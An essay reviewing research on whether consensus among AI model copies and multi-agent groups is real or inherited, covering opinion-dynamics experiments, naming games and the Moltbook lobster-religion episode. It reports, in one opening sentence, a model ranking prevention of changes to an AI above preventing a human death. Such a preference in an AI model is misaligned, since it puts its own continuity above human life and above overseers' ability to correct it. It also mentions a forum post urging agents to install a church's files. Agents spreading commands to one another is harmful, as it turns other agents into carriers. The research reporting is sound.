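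The models' values stayed in broadly the same order across tasks. When Trhlik and colleagues had the models rank 50 outcomes, from nuclear war to small sums of money, the rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96. But some of the remaining differences are important. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a modification to an AI above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

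Copies of a model would probably endorse a norm as basic as "saving a life matters more than receiving money" under most prompts, but their answers to the pharmacist's question about a harmless error are less likely to be stable. Greater stability wouldn't show that the answers were right. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training that made a model change its verdict less often when the options were reversed (6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%). But when the two sides of a dispute each told their story, the model still agreed with whoever was telling it about as often as before (44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3%).

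### Agreement where there is no right answer

Models also repeat themselves on questions that have many reasonable answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto or a product description. They drew 50 responses to each request from every model at a temperature of 1, and report detailed results for 25 models. To compare two responses, they used a program to turn each into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

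When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto word for word. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

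In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores exaggerate the repetition. Two responses to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they score highly even if their ideas differ. Using responses from Jiang and colleagues' models, they found that pairs expressing different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some of the repetition is therefore real, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

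Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that one idea can dominate. In their test with 15 newer models, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time included a river. Across twelve topics, the most common idea made up 48% of the responses they could classify. Its share fell to about 34% when the prompt asked for startling imagery or for something other language models wouldn't write.

The models can't agree that time is a river because of a fact they all learned, since time is not literally a river. Similarly, agreement on a moral question, even among models from different companies, doesn't prove that there is a moral fact behind it.

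Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people have been calling time a river since Heraclitus. The models may be repeating a common human choice. The same could be true of their judgments about lying. If the thousand copies condemn lying because nearly everyone whose writing they learned from condemns it, then the evidence against lying is that human agreement, which the pharmacist had probably taken into account before she asked.

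## Did the agents reach the consensus together, or start with it?

Suppose the pharmacist now puts the copies in a shared chat instead of asking each one separately about lying, and after an hour they all condemn the lie. As with the drug question, she can't tell from the final count whether the discussion produced their agreement, because they might all have condemned the lie before the chat began.

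The same problem affects research on simulated societies, in which agents start with different roles or opinions, exchange messages and often end up with a shared view or custom. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that seeing a collective pattern isn't enough to identify the rule that produced it. The first check is to run the same agents without any contact.

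### What the agents do alone

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had ten agents discuss claims that are well established as true or false, such as the claim that global warming is a hoax. All the agents ran on GPT-3.5, and each played a person with an assigned opinion on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Two agents started at each point on the scale, so the average opinion was 0. In each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a message and another read it and responded. When the claims were false, the average opinion fell to −1.33, and the standard deviation fell from 1.49 to 0.60.

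The agents had moved closer to one another and to the truth, and Chuang and colleagues concluded that the model itself has a bias towards accurate information. If the agents had only averaged their views, the group would have stayed near 0. Agents that never communicated, and simply reported their opinion ten times, also drifted towards the truth. In another run, all ten agents started out strongly convinced that global warming is a hoax, and they still ended at −1.3, even though none of them began with doubts that could have persuaded the others.

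Contested questions have no accurate answer for agents to drift towards. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration and whether politics should move left or right. The agents played people such as a nurse or a shop owner, with equal numbers assigned to each side. They ran on one of three small open models and wrote for ten rounds. Fadel and colleagues also ran each group from the same first-round texts but let each agent see only its own earlier writing. A separate model scored each text from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for).

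| | First round | Tenth round, alone | Tenth round, in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the agents' positions | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Average distance from neutral | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The same agents ended up less varied in groups than alone in 98 of 108 comparisons, so discussion seems to have had an effect. But slightly more than half of the fall in variance also happened when agents had no contact with each other. Someone who had watched only the groups would have attributed the whole fall to discussion. Nearly all of the fall among solitary agents came between the first and second rounds. Only the first prompt told agents how strongly to argue, so many of them may have stopped playing their assigned roles after it.

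Discussion had a clearer effect on how far agents were from neutral. Agents became more moderate when alone and more extreme in groups. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still had a position was on the same side, so these groups didn't settle on a compromise.

The control also has to match how much the agents write. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave copies of a Qwen model a short personality questionnaire before and after 30 rounds of conversation about dividing a budget. The copies' scores, summed over five traits, shifted by about 0.9 points more than those of copies that had the same instructions but no conversation. But copies that spent the 30 rounds writing privately showed about three quarters of this extra shift, and the remaining 0.2 points or so could easily be chance. Most of the apparent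 effect of conversation may therefore come from writing at length about a budget.

### Starting from different opinions

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, instead starts groups of the same agents from different average opinions, on a scale from 0 to 100, and compares where they finish. Groups that start higher will finish higher if the agents average their views, but all the groups will finish in the same place if the model's own leaning determines the result.

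Yang bases the test on a simple model of opinion change. In each round, an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of three things: its neighbours' current opinions (weight γ), the model's own leaning p (weight η), and the agent's starting opinion (the remaining weight, 1 − γ − η). Suppose that all agents are equally influential and that the group starts with an average of m₀. Its average m stops changing when

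m = γm + (1 − γ − η)m₀ + ηp.

Solving for m gives

m = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp, where κ = η/(1 − γ).

So κ is the weight of the model's leaning in the final result. If we plot the final averages of many groups against their starting averages, the slope of the line is 1 − κ.

Suppose the model's leaning is 10. With γ = 0.4 and η = 0.3, κ is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The table compares this case with the two extremes.

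| | Group starting at 20 | Group starting at 50 | Group starting at 80 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure averaging (κ = 0) | 20 | 50 | 80 | 1 |
| Equal weight (κ = 0.5) | 15 | 30 | 45 | 0.5 |
| Leaning prevails (κ = 1) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

This test needs more than one group, because a group that started at 10 would finish at 10 in all three cases. A slope of 1 shows averaging only if the agents' opinions also moved closer together, since agents that never changed their minds would produce the same slope.

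Yang ran the test with four models on six claims. Four of the claims were debatable and concerned remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food. The table shows how many points the groups' averages moved.

| Claim | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debatable claims (largest movement, either direction) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
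| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

On the debatable claims, every model's groups finished almost exactly at their starting average. On the two false claims, the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups moved most of the way toward the answer their model gives when asked alone, the DeepSeek groups moved part of the way, and the Gemini groups hardly moved toward it. For Claude on the flat Earth claim, the slope was −0.07, which makes κ about 1. The groups started at 48 on average, and Claude gives about 2 when asked alone, so the formula predicts a fall of 46 points, close to the measured fall of 46.2.

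Opinions can't fall below 0, which might have distorted these results, so Yang repeated the test on quantities in the middle of the scale, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (71). The slope was 0.00 for Qwen3.7 Max, so its groups finished near 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90. It was also close to zero for Claude and GPT-5.5, but 1.01 for DeepSeek and Gemini. The slope can also differ between facts for the same model. On the percentage of water in the human body, it was 0.72 for both Claude and GPT-5.5, so their groups mostly kept their starting averages.

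Even a slope near 1 doesn't show that the agents were persuading one another. When Yang showed agents a number without attributing it to anyone, it moved them about as much as the same number presented as a neighbour's opinion. The agents may just be averaging in any number they see.

Yang argues that Chuang and colleagues' conclusion combined two processes: agents average their opinions on debatable claims, and they follow the model's own leaning on settled facts. Yang argues that the second happens only in some models. This is a good reason not to generalise from GPT-3.5, but the evidence comes from newer models and Yang's own six claims, so it doesn't show that Chuang and colleagues were wrong about GPT-3.5. They had tested only claims with known answers, and had already seen signs of the model's leaning in a control where the agents didn't interact.

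Their results also suggest that the strength of a leaning depends on wording. The group that started out convinced that global warming is a hoax moved 3.3 of the 4 points towards the truthful end of the scale. When the claim was instead that global warming is real, a group that unanimously denied it moved only 0.8 points. If the model's leaning was at the truthful end both times and the groups had settled, κ was about 0.83 with the first wording and 0.20 with the second.

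Other researchers have also found large differences between models. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), accounting for a model's own bias improved predictions of opinion change more than any other mechanism tested. Llama 3.1 followed its bias almost exclusively, while Qwen3 gave the most weight to its neighbours. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that groups from some model families end up outside the range of their members' starting opinions, which averaging alone cannot produce.

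### How often groups end where the model leans

*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares a group's final majority with the answer the model gives when asked alone, using 710 ethical dilemmas and 1,044 questions about public issues in the news. Each agent received some of the relevant facts and an instruction to start from yes or no. After three rounds of discussion, the majority matched the model's direct answer in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the set of questions and whose messages each agent could read.

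Wan and colleagues conclude that consensus is anchored to the answer the model already favoured. The effect seems real but moderate, since at least a quarter or so of the groups settled on the opposite answer. Some groups would also match the model by chance. If the groups and the model each answered yes to 70% of questions, they would agree 58% of the time even if their answers to particular questions were unrelated.

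### Names that no agent started with

The best evidence that agents can create a consensus together comes from a naming game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent chose one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five encounters, but its prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a population.

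At first the agents rarely chose the same letter, but eventually whole populations used a single one. Populations of three of the four models agreed within about 15 rounds, and populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. The winning letter differed from run to run, so the weights and the prompt alone did not determine it. If 24 agents chose independently among ten equally likely letters, they would all choose the same one about once in 10^23 attempts.

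When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, every population settled on "A". Individual agents overwhelmingly preferred "A" before their first encounter, so they started with this consensus.

Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, tested more directly whether interaction matters. Ten agents played a similar game with invented labels, and in some runs the prompt omitted the record of earlier partners' choices. None of the 45 runs without this record ended in consensus, compared with 76 of the 90 runs with it. Without the record, two agents still matched 21% to 26% of the time, depending on the model, whereas picking among the ten labels with equal probability would give 10%. A shared preference for certain labels could explain the extra matches, but the agents reached consensus only when they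 could respond to one another's choices.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also found that populations can come to favour a name that their members didn't initially favour. When the only choices were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. By their third encounter, agents chose M 56% of the time, and M was more likely than Q to become the population's convention.

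The preference appears in how agents respond to failure. Suppose a Llama agent has failed to match its partner twice, first choosing M when its partner chose Q, then choosing Q when its partner chose M. It chooses M next 85% of the time. If the failures came in the opposite order, an agent that treated the letters alike would choose Q 85% of the time, but the Llama agents choose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this make M slightly more common, so agents match on it more often and then use it more.

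This collective bias is partly present in single agents. A researcher could find it by giving one copy an invented history of failed matches and asking for its next choice. The preference is in the weights, but it affects the answers only when the prompt includes certain histories, which the encounters supply. A full comparison with copies asked alone would therefore have to include the prompts that agents see during a discussion as well as the opening prompt.

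Used alone, Yang's test could misclassify such a case. Llama 3.1 populations that began with everyone using Q switched to M without outside pressure. Because they finish at M wherever they start, the slope would be near zero, just as it would be if the agents had visibly leaned towards M from the outset. Only their even split on their first choice shows that they didn't. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that coordination can strengthen, create or reverse the biases of individual agents, depending on how many there are.

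### Had the agents read about the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models may only be reproducing research they were trained on, since social scientists have studied games like this for decades. They showed the instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the instructions resembled. Most models recognised a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat the same choice. Many also predicted that play would converge on a single choice.

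They also argue that the simulation makes agreement trivial. After two agents match on a name, the program cuts each agent's list down to that name, which makes further matches on it more likely.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that this rule is a standard part of the game and helps only the pair that matched. Different pairs match on different names, so the population would stay divided if agents stuck to their first success. They also asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. Every model answered that it had one opponent, so the models probably weren't using knowledge of how populations behave to make their choices.

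Their strongest point is that having read about the game wouldn't let an agent predict which of several equivalent letters will win, and wouldn't explain why a population abandons an established name. In the original experiments, agents that always used the other name could convert everyone else. For one Llama model, 2% of the population was enough to overturn the weaker of two names, although for another model and name it took 67%. An agent merely following the textbook advice to repeat what works should have kept the established name.

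The reply seems convincing about where these conventions came from. Training may well have taught the models to repeat a successful choice and to copy their partner after a failure, but the winning letter still depended on who met whom. The objection is stronger against using such experiments as evidence about how human societies form conventions, because the models may have learned these strategies from descriptions of people. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that people are also influenced by what they study. Economics students, for example, are more likely than others to play coordination games the way the theory predicts.

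### The lobster religion on Moltbook

Outside a laboratory, people can also cause agents to agree. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026, and within two days agents were posting about Crustafarianism, a religion based on lobsters and the shedding of shells. The posts attracted worldwide attention because the agents appeared to have developed the religion among themselves.

There was little consensus in the first place. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) counted 153 posts in the religion's section of the forum and 51 subscribers out of 27,269 agents, or about one in 500. According to *Mind Viruses* (2026), a single agent wrote most of the posts about the religion. One of those posts urged agents to recruit others and included a command for installing the church's files. Other agents wrote fewer than ten posts repeating the installation instructions.

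In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) argues that people were behind the Church of Molt, a religion on Moltbook. Its first post, on 29 January, announced that the church was open and that "63 Prophet seats remain". Agents on Moltbook normally wake on a fixed schedule, often every four hours, but the agent that wrote this post posted irregularly, which Li takes as a sign that a person was prompting it. Moltbook then went offline for 44 hours after a security breach, and operators had to log their agents in again. The religion's share of posts fell from 0.51% before the breach to 0.18% afterwards.

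This evidence is weaker than it looks. By Li's measure, 55% of the accounts with enough posts to classify were irregular, so a randomly chosen author would more likely than not be irregular too. The fall in posts could reflect fading novelty, since all six themes Li traced became less common after the restart. Li also describes the restart inconsistently, writing in one place that operators had to reconnect regularly posting agents and in another that these agents needed no manual reconfiguration. Human authorship is still quite plausible, especially because the breach had let anyone post as any agent.

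*Let There Be Claws* (2026) leaves open whether the religious language came from shared prompts, from coordination among the agents, or from both. To separate these explanations, a researcher could give copies of a model the forum's instructions without any posts and ask each to invent a religion. Many might choose shells and molting because the site is called Moltbook. If they didn't, the next step would be to check whether agents became more likely to adopt the religion after reading posts about it.

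### Consensus that is real and wrong

Even clear proof that agents reached a view together wouldn't show that the view is true. In Yang's test on how much of the Earth's surface is water, the models answered about 71% when asked alone, but Gemini groups that started around 15% also finished around 15%. Their final answer came from the opinions in the group, and it was badly wrong. The Qwen groups got the right answer because the model's leaning overrode the opinions they started with.

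Interaction can also create errors that weren't there at the start. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight small models changed the probability they gave a claim after reading another agent's message, then used the results to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. For four of the eight models, the simulated populations became confident of false claims, however the agents were connected. Each exchange tended to raise the average probability slightly, whether or not the claim was true. If the average rose by one percentage point a round, for example, a population that started at 30% would be nearly certain after 70 rounds.

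Discussion might still help if each agent brings facts that the others lack, but only if the group retains those facts. In Wan and colleagues' news discussions, groups of GPT-4.1 agents that could all read one another lost 68% of the important facts over three rounds, compared with 19% for agents that wrote for three rounds without contact. Wan and colleagues also gave groups moral cases that a single copy had judged correctly with all the facts, and the groups got 19% of them wrong. The comparison isn't fair, because on cases chosen this way the groups could only match the single copy or do worse. But it does show that a group can wrongly answer a question that its own model can answer correctly.

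A hospital that only needs its agents to use one name for a drug can accept whatever name they choose. But for the question about lying, the pharmacist should record each copy's answer before the discussion starts. If the copies already condemned the lie, the discussion hasn't given her a thousand new opinions. If they changed their minds, she can look through the messages to find out why. An agent might have found a study of what happens when patients discover such lies, and she could check that study herself. If the messages contain only agents agreeing with one another, she has no more reason to condemn the lie than before they talked.
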